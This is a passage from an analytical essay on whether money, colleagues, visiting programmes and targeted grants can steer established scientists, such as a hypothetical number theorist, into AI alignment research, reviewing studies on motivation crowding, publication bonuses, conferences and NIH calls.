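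The Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least cited paper from before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues treat these flops as a sign of risk-taking. The flops are weaker evidence of that than they seem, because the Hughes scientists published more papers overall and the share of flops may hardly have changed.

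The subject keywords on their papers are better evidence of their research topics. After their appointment, the Hughes scientists used newer keywords than the comparison group, and their keywords were more likely to change. A wider range of journals also cited their work. These changes go beyond the expansion of existing projects that Myers and Tham's survey suggested, perhaps because the Hughes scientists had much less to fear from failure.

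Azoulay and colleagues could not get data on the scientists whom Hughes narrowly rejected, who would have made a better comparison group. The Hughes panel also looked closely at each candidate's future plans, so it may have picked people who were about to change direction anyway. And Hughes gave its scientists larger budgets and more prestige as well as more freedom, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from freedom alone.

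Even if freedom caused all of the change, Hughes had not chosen a problem for the scientists to move towards. A new keyword can also mean a fairly small step within biology. The study shows that established scientists, many of them close to tenure when Hughes appointed them, will try new things when their funding is secure, but it gives no reason to expect them to try AI alignment.

A funder with a particular problem in mind could still use grants like these by choosing scientists who are already inclined to work on it. In the terms of Aghion and colleagues, α would be close to one for these scientists, so the funder would get most of the work it wanted without paying for control. Jacob Tsimerman was already inclined to change subject before he joined OpenAI, and a grant without conditions might have supported the change while he stayed in his university post. But few established scientists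 are inclined to work in a neglected field, so a funder could make only a few such grants.

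## The case that payment weakens scientists' own interest

The decision rule adds pay and interest together, which assumes that the number theorist finds alignment equally interesting however much the foundation pays her. Many psychologists doubt this. According to motivation crowding theory, an outside reward can weaken a person's intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something because it is interesting or satisfying in itself. Economists call this crowding out. A reward can also strengthen that motivation, which they call crowding in.

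Crowding out would do the most harm after the money stops. In one version of the earlier example, the number theorist had come to prefer alignment by $50,000, so she stayed with it when the five years ended. If taking the money had lowered the value she put on alignment by $110,000, she would instead prefer number theory by $60,000. Catching up with number theory would cost her only $50,000, so she would go back.

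### Puzzles, headlines and praise

The psychologist Edward Deci began this argument with experiments from his doctoral research, published in 1971 as *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*. In the best known of them, 24 students came to three sessions on different days and worked on Soma puzzles, fitting blocks together to match pictures. In the middle of each session, the experimenter left for eight minutes, telling the student to do anything they liked in a room with magazines and more puzzles. Deci secretly timed how long each student kept working on the puzzles and took this as a measure of interest, because nobody was asking or paying for the work during that time.

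In the second session, one group received $1 for every puzzle they solved. Before the third, the experimenter told them that the money had run out. They then spent much less of their free time on the puzzles than they had in the first session. Students who had never been paid also cut back, but by less. Most psychologists of the time would have expected the paid students to return to their original level of interest.

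Deci then tried the same thing with student newspaper staff. For three weeks he paid one team of four headline writers 50 cents a headline and a second team nothing. In the weeks after the payments ended, the unpaid team kept getting faster but the paid team hardly improved. In a third experiment he repeated the puzzle sessions with praise instead of money, and the students who received praise kept their interest while the others lost some of theirs.

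This was weak evidence. The main result was only marginally significant, and the newspaper experiment had eight participants. In *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico accept that a journal would very likely reject Deci's paper today, even though Richard Ryan developed a general theory of motivation with Deci. They argue that later experiments with other tasks and other people found the same effect. In one, children who had received an award for drawing later drew less in their free time than children who had not.

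Deci's explanation was that a reward can make people feel controlled by somebody else, so that they see the money as their reason for doing the task, but it can also show them that they are good at it. Payment for each solved puzzle mostly makes people feel controlled, while praise mostly shows them that they are doing well. In experiments published in 1972, Deci found that paying people simply for turning up did not reduce their interest, presumably because the money did not depend on what they did with the puzzles. Praise can also feel controlling. Ryan and two colleagues found in 1983 that it raised interest only when it informed people about their performance without pressuring them.

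On this account, a grant that pays out when a scientist reaches each milestone is more likely to weaken interest than a salary, and an honour for good work might even strengthen it. Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack's *A Field Experiment on Incentives for Prosocial Tasks* provides some support from outside the laboratory. A public health organization offered its agents a small financial reward, a large one, a non-financial reward or an ordinary volunteer contract, and the non-financial reward produced the most effort.

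### What an offer of money tells the person who receives it

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole wanted to explain crowding out without assuming that people simply dislike receiving rewards. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, treat the offer itself as information. In their model, an employer knows how unpleasant a task is, while a worker has only a rough idea. The worker takes on the task if

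p(v + b) > c

where p is the chance of success, v is what success is worth to him, b is the bonus for success, and c is how unpleasant he expects the work to be, measured in money. A larger bonus makes the left side larger. However, an employer who knows that a task is tedious has more reason to fear that workers will refuse it, and so offers more for it. A worker who understands this will raise his estimate of c when he sees a large bonus.

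Suppose that success is worth $20,000 to a worker, that he has an even chance of it, and that he puts the unpleasantness of the work at $9,000. He would do it for no extra pay, since half of $20,000 is more than $9,000. His employer then offers a $12,000 bonus for success. The worker decides that the work must be worse than he thought and raises his estimate of its unpleasantness to $12,000. He still accepts, because half of $32,000 is $16,000. When the employer withdraws the bonus, he stops, because the task is again worth only $10,000 to him and he now puts its unpleasantness at $12,000. He would have kept working if the employer had never offered the bonus.

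Bénabou and Tirole argue that a person may not find out how unpleasant the work is by doing it, because he may give up before he learns, and he cannot learn quickly if the benefits come much later. This is often true of research, where a scientist may not know for years whether a new line of work was worth following.

The same reasoning applies to ability. If the employer is the better judge of whether the worker will succeed, a large bonus for success suggests doubt, and a small one suggests trust. Bénabou and Tirole illustrate the opposite case with Tom Sawyer, who gets other boys to paint his aunt's fence by making them pay to do it. They also cite a survey in which Swiss citizens' support for a proposed nuclear waste site nearby fell by half when the government offered compensation. Perhaps the offer made the site seem more dangerous, though some people may have resented what looked like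 a bribe.

This explanation only works if the person offering the money knows something the other person does not. A foundation is a poor judge of whether a number theorist has talent or would enjoy a problem, but it may know more than she does about alignment, which is a young field. Bénabou and Tirole expect the effect to be stronger in new occupations than in standard jobs. If the foundation offers her several times her salary to work on a subject she hardly knows, she might reasonably wonder why nobody will do it for less.

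If funders offer the largest sums to the people they think most able, a large offer is a compliment and should strengthen interest. A Fields medallist would probably take an offer of $5 million this way. Bénabou and Tirole show that an employer can also signal confidence with a payment that does not depend on results, because the employer would not offer it to somebody they expected to fail.

They also point out that employers offer the largest bonuses for the work people least want to do, so someone who only compares bonuses with effort might wrongly conclude that bonuses discourage people. The same could happen in science funding. Agencies reserve money for subjects that attract too few researchers, so a subject could have a lot of money and few researchers even if the money were helping.

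### The dispute over the experiments

Psychologists have argued for decades about how often crowding out happens. A 1994 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies, concluded that the effect was minimal, and a 1996 article called it a "myth". Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, call the 1994 analysis seriously flawed. According to their side of the debate, it contained numerical errors and misclassified some experiments.

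They had already published an analysis of 128 studies, *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). It reports each effect as d, the difference between rewarded and unrewarded people in standard deviations. Rewards simply for working on a task reduced the time people later chose to spend on it (d = −0.40), as did rewards for finishing it (−0.36) and for doing it well (−0.28). If these times follow a bell curve, a d of −0.40 means that the average rewarded person spent less time on the task than about two thirds of the unrewarded people. Praise and other positive feedback increased the time people chose to spend (d = 0.33).

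Self-reported interest fell much less, by 0.15 when people were rewarded for working on the task and 0.17 when they were rewarded for finishing it. Some people may therefore have stopped for reasons other than liking the activity less. Tangible rewards also tended to harm children's motivation more than college students', so it is risky to assume the same effect in a 50-year-old professor.

Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022), in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, reviewed more than 100 earlier tests and found that these typically left out some measures of performance, which might have pointed the other way. In the usual design, people are paid in one session and unexpectedly not paid in the next, so they may perform worse because they are annoyed rather than because they have lost interest. Their own field experiment kept this design but used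 a fuller set of measures. Students tasted and rated cookies, a job chosen because people enjoy it. Their output, productivity and quitting rates fitted standard economic theory better than the idea that pay crowds out interest. There were signs that disappointed expectations of pay had reduced the quality of the work, but Esteves-Sorenson and Broce treat this finding as more speculative.

*Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli and colleagues, 2014) combined 183 samples from schools, workplaces and sport, covering more than 212,000 people. People with more intrinsic motivation performed better whether or not there were incentives, though the connection was weaker when the reward depended directly on performance. Intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of the work, while incentives better predicted the quantity. These are correlations,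 so they don't show that paying someone makes the work worse. But a funder of alignment research presumably wants a few very good ideas more than a large number of papers, and would therefore have reason to care about researchers' own interest in the work.

Economists usually expect pay to improve performance, but their own experiments provide surprisingly little support for this. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies and converted them into partial correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely performance follows pay after allowing for other factors. The average was only 0.046. Journals and researchers tend to favour clear positive results, and by one estimate statistically significant results were almost three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Correcting for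 this lowered the average to about 0.02, with an average close to zero in field experiments and about 0.07 in laboratory experiments. Before the correction, larger rewards did no better than smaller ones.

These results count against the expectation that bonuses make people work much better, but they are not strong support for crowding out either. The raw average effect was higher for appealing tasks (0.069) than for unappealing ones (0.025), the reverse of what crowding theory predicts. Cala and colleagues also note that none of the psychologists' meta-analyses had corrected for publication bias. Correcting for it could shrink the −0.40 figure. They also report that the median experiment in a related group of 82 papers had only 15 people per condition, and small experiments give erratic results.

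The two sets of findings are compatible, since Deci and colleagues measured what people do after pay ends, and Cala and colleagues measured how well they perform while they can earn it. The period after pay ends matters more for redirecting scientists. Neither set is much evidence on whether people will take a job. Moretti and Wilson estimate that scientists in companies did move for higher take-home pay, and a person might well change jobs for money without then working harder.

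### Paying scientists for papers

Universities in several countries have paid scientists cash for publishing in prestigious journals. Enago's *Are Pay-to-Publish Policies Making Chinese Scientists Rich?* reports a survey by Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu of 100 Chinese universities that had posted their bonuses online. In 2016, the average bonus for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* was $43,783. Pénin's *Motivation crowding-out* (2012) reviews the research on motivation and warns that such payments could have a "hidden cost", because most scientists already have other reasons to do research.

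The best direct evidence on whether scientists' attitudes toward bonuses matter comes from South Korea. Kim and Bak (2020), in *Reconciliation Between Monetary Incentives and Motivation Crowding-Out*, followed professors at one university for nine years, during which it increased its bonuses for papers in high-ranking journals. Professors who said they found the bonuses supportive published more papers in higher-impact journals as the bonuses rose, while those who found them controlling showed no significant change.

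This fits Deci's distinction, but the professors who disliked the bonuses did not start publishing less, which they would have done if the money had badly damaged their motivation. Professors who expect to earn bonuses also have a reason to approve of them, so success may have shaped their opinions as well as their opinions shaping their success. Only 30 professors leaned towards seeing the bonuses as controlling, while 145 leaned the other way, so Kim and Bak split the group at the median for their main analysis. They report similar results with the original split.

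A comparison of 162 government research institutions and university units in Denmark found that financial incentives to publish increased publications more where employees considered the incentives supportive. The opinions came from union representatives, who may not have spoken for every researcher.

Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011), in *Changing Incentives to Publish*, studied papers submitted to the journal *Science* from 30 countries between 2000 and 2009. Eleven of the countries introduced a new incentive to publish during that time. China, South Korea and Turkey paid scientists a cash bonus for each paper, which could be worth about 7.5% of a salary in Turkey and 50% or more in China. Germany and Spain linked publication to salary or promotion. The other six, including Australia and Norway, gave more money to universities that published well. Franzoni and colleagues compared each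 country before and after the change, allowing for research spending and worldwide trends.

| Incentive | Change in papers submitted | Change in papers published |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus per paper | +46% | No significant change |
| Salary or promotion | +12% | +34% |
| Money for the university | +24% | No significant change |

The percentages come from The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. Scientists offered cash bonuses submitted many more papers without getting more accepted, so the main result was extra work for editors and reviewers. The simplest explanation is that the bonuses encouraged scientists to try their luck with papers they would otherwise have sent elsewhere, which needn't involve any loss of interest in the research.

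The comparison between cash and career incentives is less secure than it looks in the table. Only three countries introduced cash bonuses and only two introduced career incentives, and Franzoni and colleagues say they could not test whether the policies caused the changes. The rise in submissions under career incentives disappeared when they used a different measure of each country's research. *Science* also publishes only about 800 papers a year, so one country can publish more there only if others publish less. Career incentives such as salary and promotion are also worth money. If the difference is real, it suggests that scientists respond better to a lasting reward for good work than to a single payment for one paper.

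All of these schemes rewarded papers on any topic. A foundation that paid a bonus for each paper on alignment would also tempt scientists to relabel their existing work as alignment research.

### Who comes when the pay is high

High pay could also change which scientists accept an offer, even if it changes nobody's interest. At a low salary, only those who already find a new problem attractive will move to it. Each increase brings in people who like the problem a little less, and who therefore have less reason to stay when the pay ends and more reason to relabel their existing work to fit it.

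Two field experiments tested this with health workers. In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) varied what people in Uganda were told about likely earnings in a new job as a village health promoter. Higher figures attracted more applicants, but people also took them as a sign that the job did less good for the community. Those who cared most about helping others became less likely to apply, and such people stayed longest and performed best once hired. Hardly anybody knew what the new job involved, so the result fits Bénabou and Tirole's argument that an offer of money carries information.

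*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports a more encouraging result from Zambia. When the government recruited for a new health post, its advertisements stressed career prospects in some districts and service to the community in others. The career advertisements drew applicants who, on average, cared less about helping others, but there was no such difference among the most able applicants, who got the jobs. The health workers hired through the career advertisements performed better than those hired through the service advertisements, and child malnutrition fell further in the areas they served. The advertisements varied career prospects rather than pay, so this is only indirect evidence about high salaries.

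The difference between the two results matters to a funder because a less committed pool of applicants does little harm if the funder can pick out the able and interested people in it. Recruiters can do this fairly well with health workers by interviewing and testing them. It is harder to tell whether a famous mathematician who says he has become fascinated by alignment really has. The best guide would be what he did before the offer, as in Jacob Tsimerman's case.

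Even when a funder invites particular scientists instead of taking applications, the terms of the offer affect who accepts. Judging by Roach and Sauermann's surveys, an offer with high pay and tight restrictions would appeal most to scientists who care about money and least to those who want to advance knowledge. An alignment funder presumably prefers the second group.

### Payments to avoid

The evidence is most unfavourable to payments for each piece of work, such as a bonus per paper or a fee per milestone. A fixed salary or grant is safer because the money does not depend on what the scientist does each week. Small conditional payments seem an especially bad idea. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which paying people for correct answers on an intelligence test made them do worse unless the payment was high enough. If a funder must set conditions, it should explain them as a way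 of supporting the work, as Kim and Bak recommend to universities. It should also say at the start when the money will end, since people who lose pay unexpectedly may do worse out of disappointment alone.

None of this is a good reason to avoid paying scientists well. Almost all the experiments used students, children or members of the public, who had known the task for minutes or hours. Top scientists have usually worked on their problems for decades, and their interest may be much harder to weaken. Dessi and Rustichini found in *Strong intrinsic motivation* (2015) that challenging tasks that reveal a person's ability can create an interest that money does not affect. Much research in mathematics seems to fit this description, although their experiment did not involve mathematicians.

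The studies of scientists counted papers but did not look at their topics. Nobody in this literature has measured whether established scientists lose interest in a topic because a funder paid them to work on it. The nearest evidence is Myers's comparison of applicants who won targeted NIH grants with those who lost. If the grants had weakened the winners' interest, they should have ended up doing less work on the agency's topic than the losers. Myers found only that the winners' extra work faded, as one would expect if the grants had temporarily increased their work on the topic without changing their interest in it.

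## The case that problems and colleagues move scientists, and the record of visiting programmes

Many scientists who have changed subject say they moved because of a problem and a person, and seldom mention an offer of money. On this view, established scientists move when a problem looks solvable with the skills they already have and people they respect are working on it. A funder's money is then mainly useful for bringing scientists together with the problem and those people. If good colleagues help enough with a scientist's interest, relearning and standing, the extra pay (W in the decision rule) can be small or zero.

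Robert Solow, who won a Nobel Prize in economics, expected as a young man to make his career in statistics and probability models. Then he began talking regularly with Paul Samuelson, another laureate, and his interests moved towards "straight economics". *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) quotes him as saying that the location of his office had a major influence on the direction of his career.

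### Physicists who changed field

Larry Abbott moved from particle physics to neuroscience and has stayed there for over 30 years, which counts as full redirection. According to Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid-career pivot* (2024), he was at Brandeis University in the mid-1980s and expected a long wait for new data in particle physics. He happened to visit the laboratory of the neuroscientist Eve Marder, and they began talking regularly. Once, he made a suggestion related to her research, and a week later she told him he was wrong. Getting an answer so quickly convinced him that he was right to switch.

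Abbott had no reputation, grants or students in neuroscience, and he says he was terrified. Marder mentored him and published with him, which gave him some legitimacy. Abbott kept his physics funding from the US Department of Energy, whose officials, he says, ignored his change of field until he won a neuroscience grant.

Money played a similar part in other moves. Geoffrey West, a theorist who spent much of his career at Los Alamos National Laboratory, turned to biology in his fifties and paid for his early work in the field with funding intended for something else. Mark Raizen, an experimental physicist at the University of Texas, used unrestricted money from his endowed chair, a professorship with its own fund, to change subject. Both physicists needed money they could spend on the new subject, but they didn't need a funder to choose it for them.

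They also had reasons to leave. Abbott was waiting for data, and Raizen was tired of hearing the same talks. West had begun to look elsewhere partly because the United States had cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator. Jacob Tsimerman gave a similar account in 2026, after watching AI solve problems he might have worked on. If other mathematicians come to feel the same way about their problems, a funder could recruit them for less money than a few years ago.

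These stories come from people whose moves worked out and who are recalling their reasons years later. Scientists who tried a new field and failed might give different reasons. The magazine also describes Alexie Leauthaud, an astrophysicist who spends about a quarter of her research time on adapting to climate change. She says the direction of this work depends on what grants she can find, so a funder can sometimes steer a scientist who has already decided to change.

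### How a visiting programme works

A thematic visiting programme tries to arrange the kind of meeting that Abbott had by chance. Organizers choose a subject and invite researchers to spend several weeks or months working on it in the same building. Senior visitors work alongside younger ones and people from neighbouring fields. The visitors are away from their teaching, and the institute usually doesn't require them to produce anything.

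The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, California, began in 1979 with a grant of $1 million a year from the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds basic research (KITP 2020). It typically runs 12 programmes a year, each lasting four weeks to four months, according to an award summary on HigherGov, a site that lists US government contracts and grants. KITP (2025) reports more than 1,400 visitors, including those who come only for four-day conferences. The average stay at a programme is 36 days (Kavli Meetings).

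A grant of $2.5 million over five years from the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and science, was to help KITP's visitors with travel costs. Welcoming it, David Gross, then the institute's director, told the student newspaper Daily Nexus that KITP was "totally unable to pay people to come here". Yet KITP reports enough demand to fill its facilities for 50 weeks a year. This is good evidence that theoretical physicists value interesting problems and good colleagues enough to leave home for a month. It doesn't show that they change subject, and their universities presumably keep paying their salaries.

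The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, in Berkeley, organizes its programmes by semester. Wikipedia's *Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing* says that it usually runs two programmes at once, each with 60 to 70 long-term participants, and that others come for short workshops. Kindora's *The Simons Foundation Inc*, a list of the foundation's grants, shows $3.75 million for the institute under 2025. If that paid for one year of programmes, it came to roughly $13,000 to $16,000 per long-term participant, though the institute may have other income. One senior scientist's pay at a leading AI company, at the bottom of the range given earlier, would cover more than 30 participants at that rate. Mathematicians have similar institutes, such as SLMath in Berkeley and the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge.

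The Simons Foundation also runs a programme for individuals, the Pivot Fellowship, which started in 2022. According to Physics Today, a successful researcher spends a year with a mentor in a new field. The foundation pays the researcher's salary, $10,000 for travel and other expenses, and $50,000 towards the mentor's research. Afterwards the fellow can apply for up to $1.5 million over five years to work in the new field.

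Nabil Iqbal, a string theorist at Durham University, had been trying to get into machine learning, but his heavy teaching load left him too little time. The fellowship gave him a year to work on a deep learning problem that involves geometry, which is close to what he already knew. He said he loved his current field and wasn't sure he would ever leave it completely. Alyssa Picchini Schaffer, who designed the programme, expects some fellows to take what they learn back to their original field. She considers this a good result, although it would not count as redirecting their research.

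### A visit in the decision rule

Suppose the foundation in the earlier example invites the number theorist to a one-term programme on alignment, then offers her the same research grant, worth $250,000 to her, with no extra pay and no reporting rules. A mentor has cut the cost of relearning from $350,000 to $200,000, and writing papers with respected people has halved her loss of standing to $75,000. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented.

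If she still prefers number theory by $100,000, the offer is worth $150,000 to her and costs her $275,000, so she goes back. If the term has led her to prefer alignment by $50,000, the offer is worth $300,000 and she accepts it. As in the earlier example, she would stay when the grant ends. Without the visit, the foundation would have had to add more than $350,000 in pay to the same grant to persuade her. The visit makes that extra pay unnecessary only if it changes what she finds interesting.

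A visit can also help a scientist who does not know whether she would enjoy the new problem. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, scientists learn which work they prefer only after they have seen it, and a term's visit lets her see it before she gives up much. An invitation without high pay also avoids the suspicion that the pay is high because the work is unpleasant.

### Whether visitors change direction

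According to an old summary of a National Science Foundation award to KITP, on the grants site Grantome, visitors "are enabled to change direction and develop expertise in new fields". This reads as a description of the institute's aims, and the summary gives no count of visitors who did so. KITP itself began with particle and condensed-matter physics and later added astrophysics, quantitative biology, atomic physics and geophysics. The programmes may have drawn physicists into these subjects, or the institute may have followed physicists who were moving anyway. The second explanation is supported by the summary, which describes the institute's activities as following the needs and interests of theoretical physics.

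Biology offers a clearer example, where a course seems to have opened a new subject. According to MBL's *Reflecting on a Super-Productive Summer with the 'Chromatin Consortium'*, researchers at a 2008 summer course at the Marine Biological Laboratory in Massachusetts were the first to observe liquid-liquid phase separation in cells, a process by which cells can form compartments without membranes. In 2013, three scientists founded a summer institute at the laboratory with money from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The money came after the discovery and let people keep meeting to work on a problem that already looked promising. This is the laboratory's own account, and the laboratory has reason to emphasize its part.

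### What happens after scientists meet

Economists have better evidence about whether meeting in person changes whom scientists work with. In 2012, Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting with less than 48 hours' notice, after it had published the programme. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin used the 2009–2012 programmes of this meeting and of a similar meeting that took place every year, which together listed 17,467 academics. They found that the cancellation made people 16% less likely to write a paper with another participant. The missing collaborations were between people at different institutions.

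This is convincing evidence that conferences create collaborations, because a storm determined which participants met. However, the median participant had published nothing in the pre-conference period that Campos and colleagues examined, so the result is largely about junior researchers.

In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues controlled who met. In 2012, Harvard offered $800,000 in small grants for new medical uses of advanced imaging, and applicants had to attend an evening event. The researchers randomly assigned the 402 attendees to rooms of about 30 to 40, where they spent 90 minutes showing each other posters of their ideas. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and participants' contact details, so people in different rooms missed only the face-to-face meeting.

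Of the pairs of people who had been in the same room, 0.28% applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of pairs from different rooms. This is an increase of 75%, but the rooms contained roughly 6,500 pairs, so the evenings produced only about eight extra pairs of joint applicants. The estimate is also imprecise, and the true increase could be close to zero or more than 100%. *Colocation and Scientific Collaboration* (Boudreau, Ganguli and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the study, reports that 66% of the applications included only one person from the event.

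Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, followed 306 of these scientists for six years and came closer to measuring research topics. They used the subject keywords that librarians and computer programs assign to biomedical papers, and counted how often one scientist's old keywords appeared for the first time in another's later papers. Talking to each other doubled this transfer among pairs who already shared a moderate number of keywords (3 to 11), but had little effect on pairs who shared very few or very many.

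This suggests that visits meant to move mathematicians into alignment will work best for those whose interests already partly overlap with it. As with the Hughes scientists, though, new keywords do not show that anybody switched topic.

Scientists in the same clinical field also cited each other less after they had talked. Lane and colleagues suspect rivalry, because people who discover they are working on similar things may not want to draw attention to each other. A programme filled with direct competitors may therefore achieve less.

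The Gordon Research Conferences resemble a short visiting programme more closely. Each brings 80 to 150 scientists to a remote place for a week to discuss one subject, with informal activities in the afternoons. Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, compared 1,254 people who attended 15 biology conferences between 1992 and 1995 with similar biologists who did not attend. Attending increased the number of papers people wrote with other participants by 9.4% if they had never written with one before, and by 19.5% if they had. Their total number of collaborations hardly changed, so the conferences mainly affected whom they chose to work with.

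Senior scientists were more likely to attend, but attendees in the first ten years after their first publication were 64% more likely than their seniors to form a collaboration with another participant. This may be because senior scientists already know most of the people they want to work with. The result is less encouraging for a funder who hopes to move leading scientists, though leading scientists are also newcomers when they enter a new field.

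Chai and Freeman also found that attendees whose earlier work and careers were more typical of the conference wrote later papers that matched its main subjects more closely, though they might have done so anyway. A molecular biologist in Britain gave a more interesting example in an interview. The biologist's group lacked confidence in its theory until a speaker from Harvard talked about "something utterly different", which convinced them that a few experiments were worth doing.

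According to *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows*, a study of NIH review panels, scientists who served on a panel together cited each other more for up to ten years, and the effect grew with the number of times they met. This is relevant here because the effect lasted and panel members tend to be established scientists. But scientists can cite each other more without changing what they work on.

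### Neighbours and topics

The best evidence that colleagues affect topics comes from laboratories that had to move. In the late 1990s the authorities began removing asbestos from the Jussieu university campus in Paris, and over 17 years they relocated laboratories in five waves, often at short notice. The laboratories had little say in who their new neighbours were. Catalini found that laboratories that became neighbours were 3.5 times more likely to collaborate with each other. Their topics and the papers they cited also grew more alike.

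When neighbouring labs moved apart, they kept collaborating about as much as before, but their research topics became less similar. If the same is true of individual scientists, a visitor who becomes interested in alignment over a term may keep her new collaborators after she goes home while her own research slowly returns to her department's topics. A funder could try to prevent this by inviting two or three people from the same department or paying for repeated visits. Catalini suspects that temporary meetings are less effective than long periods as neighbours, though they cost less.

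None of these studies measured whether senior scientists took up a new subject and kept working on it. They counted joint applications, joint papers, citations and keywords. The Jussieu study comes closest, but its unit of analysis is the laboratory, and two laboratories can grow more alike without either leaving its field.

### Whether programmes persuade visitors or select them

People who spend a month at a programme on some subject may already have been interested in it, in which case the programme only brings them together. Chai and Freeman show how much this can matter. When they compared attendees with similar people who did not attend, attending seemed to increase new joint papers with other participants about tenfold. They then allowed for the fact that some people attend because they want collaborators, by predicting attendance from distance, experience and research profile, and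 the effect fell to the 9.4% given above. Even this may be too high or too low, because experience and research profile can affect collaboration directly.

The Harvard experiment partly answers the objection. Nearly everyone there had already applied to work on imaging, and chance decided who met whom, so the people who met were no keener than the others. Meeting still affected what they did next. A programme can therefore be useful even if it attracts people who are already interested, because many such people never act on their interest. Iqbal, for example, wanted to learn machine learning before he won his fellowship, but his teaching left him no time.

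However, the experiment cannot show that a programme would interest people who had no wish to come. None of this evidence gives much support for trying to recruit a field's most eminent scientists regardless of their current interests. A visiting programme is more likely to help established scientists who are already curious about alignment or dissatisfied with their own field, and would probably cost much less than hiring them.

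A funder could test whether its own programme does more than this. If it has more good applicants than places, it can draw lots among those it ranks equally and compare what the winners and losers are publishing five years later. An alignment programme for senior theorists might be too small for that, but a record of what each visitor worked on before the visit and several years afterwards would still be more useful than attendance figures.

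## Whether targeted grants change what established scientists study

A targeted grant pays only for work on the funder's topic, whereas visiting programmes leave scientists to decide what to do afterwards. Public agencies have awarded targeted grants for many years and keep records of applicants and winners. Several researchers have compared those records with scientists' papers to see whether the money changed what the scientists studied. They found mostly small changes, and scientists tended to drift back to their old subjects.

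### How the NIH chooses a topic

The NIH announces a targeted grant in a Request for Applications, or call, and convenes a separate panel to judge the proposals. Staff told Myers that members of Congress influence the topics by asking for research on particular diseases in the agency's annual spending bills, and sometimes follow up by phone or in person. Staff also said they look for topics in "portfolio gaps", areas of science in which the NIH has no active grants. Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said one purpose of its calls was to open up neglected fields, and an alignment funder would probably say the same.

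NIH staff rarely devote a call for grant proposals to a single topic. When Congress asked for research on the Zika virus after the 2016–17 outbreak, the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call for defences against dangerous pathogens.

Myers estimated the cost of changing topic from scientists' choices between targeted calls and open grants. If changing topic cost nothing, scientists would apply to any call that paid better than the open competition until the extra applicants cancelled the advantage. If calls keep paying better, something must be keeping scientists out, and the remaining advantage measures the cost of entering.

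Myers found that applications to targeted calls still have an advantage over open applications. He reports that they are further from the applicants' earlier work, but more likely to win, and that the awards are larger. In his appendix, he estimates that first-year awards from these calls are about 9% larger than open awards in the same research area and year, and about 22% larger than open awards to the same scientist.

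Some of this advantage may reflect how dull scientists find a subject rather than how hard it is to change topic. Scientists who have neglected a subject because it bores them will want extra money to work on it even if they already have the skills. Myers acknowledges that his method would then overstate the cost of changing topic. But a funder who wants people to work on a neglected subject has to pay for both the dullness and the difficulty.

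### Measuring the distance between topics

To measure how far a call lies from a scientist's past work, Myers used a formula that the National Library of Medicine developed to find related articles. It gives two documents a score for similarity:

Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j,a) × w(j,b), where w(j,x) = λ(j,x) × √(1/f(j))

The sum runs over every topic j, and the weight w(j,x) is the importance of topic j in document x. The weight rises with λ, which depends on how often the topic appears in the document, and falls with f, how common the topic is in the whole literature. Sharing a topic that is 100 times rarer than another adds 100 times as much to the score, so two papers that both discuss a particular monkey virus score much higher than two that both discuss proteins.

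Myers scored how closely each call's objectives matched the earlier papers of each scientist who might have applied. Applicants did not always change their research as much as the call seemed to require, so he also scored how closely their proposals matched their earlier papers. He used the relationship between the two scores to predict how much the scientists who did not apply would have had to change their research.

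### The entry model

Myers treated a call as a market that scientists could enter, as a company might enter a new town. He had about 140,000 potential applicants and more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. In only about one pairing in 1,800 did the scientist apply. The core of his model is

Pr(apply) = α + σ × similarity + φ × purse + δ × expected rivals

where the purse is the total money in the call, σ is how much similarity attracts scientists, φ is how much money attracts them, and δ, which is negative, is how much competition puts them off. The full version also allows for fixed differences between scientists, years and parts of the NIH.

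More grant money attracts a scientist, but she also knows that it will attract rivals. Ignoring this would underestimate the effect of money, yet nobody records how many rivals a scientist expects. Myers therefore first predicted every scientist's chance of applying from the money on offer and how closely their work matched the call. For each scientist, he added up the predictions for all the others to get the number of rivals to expect, then estimated the model again with that number included.

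In one version of Myers's estimates, a scientist has an average 0.055% chance of applying to a given call. Increasing the purse by one standard deviation, a typical difference between calls, raises that chance by 0.024 percentage points, or by 0.041 points if Myers accounts for rivals. Increasing the similarity between the call and the scientist's work by one standard deviation raises it by 0.175 points, about four times the larger purse effect.

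Scientists' interest in a grant call also falls quickly as its topic gets further from their own work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), Myers's main chart shows that similarity to a call affects scientists in the top 1% for similarity roughly 100 times as much as those at the 80th percentile. Most biomedical scientists are therefore very unlikely to apply to any given call.

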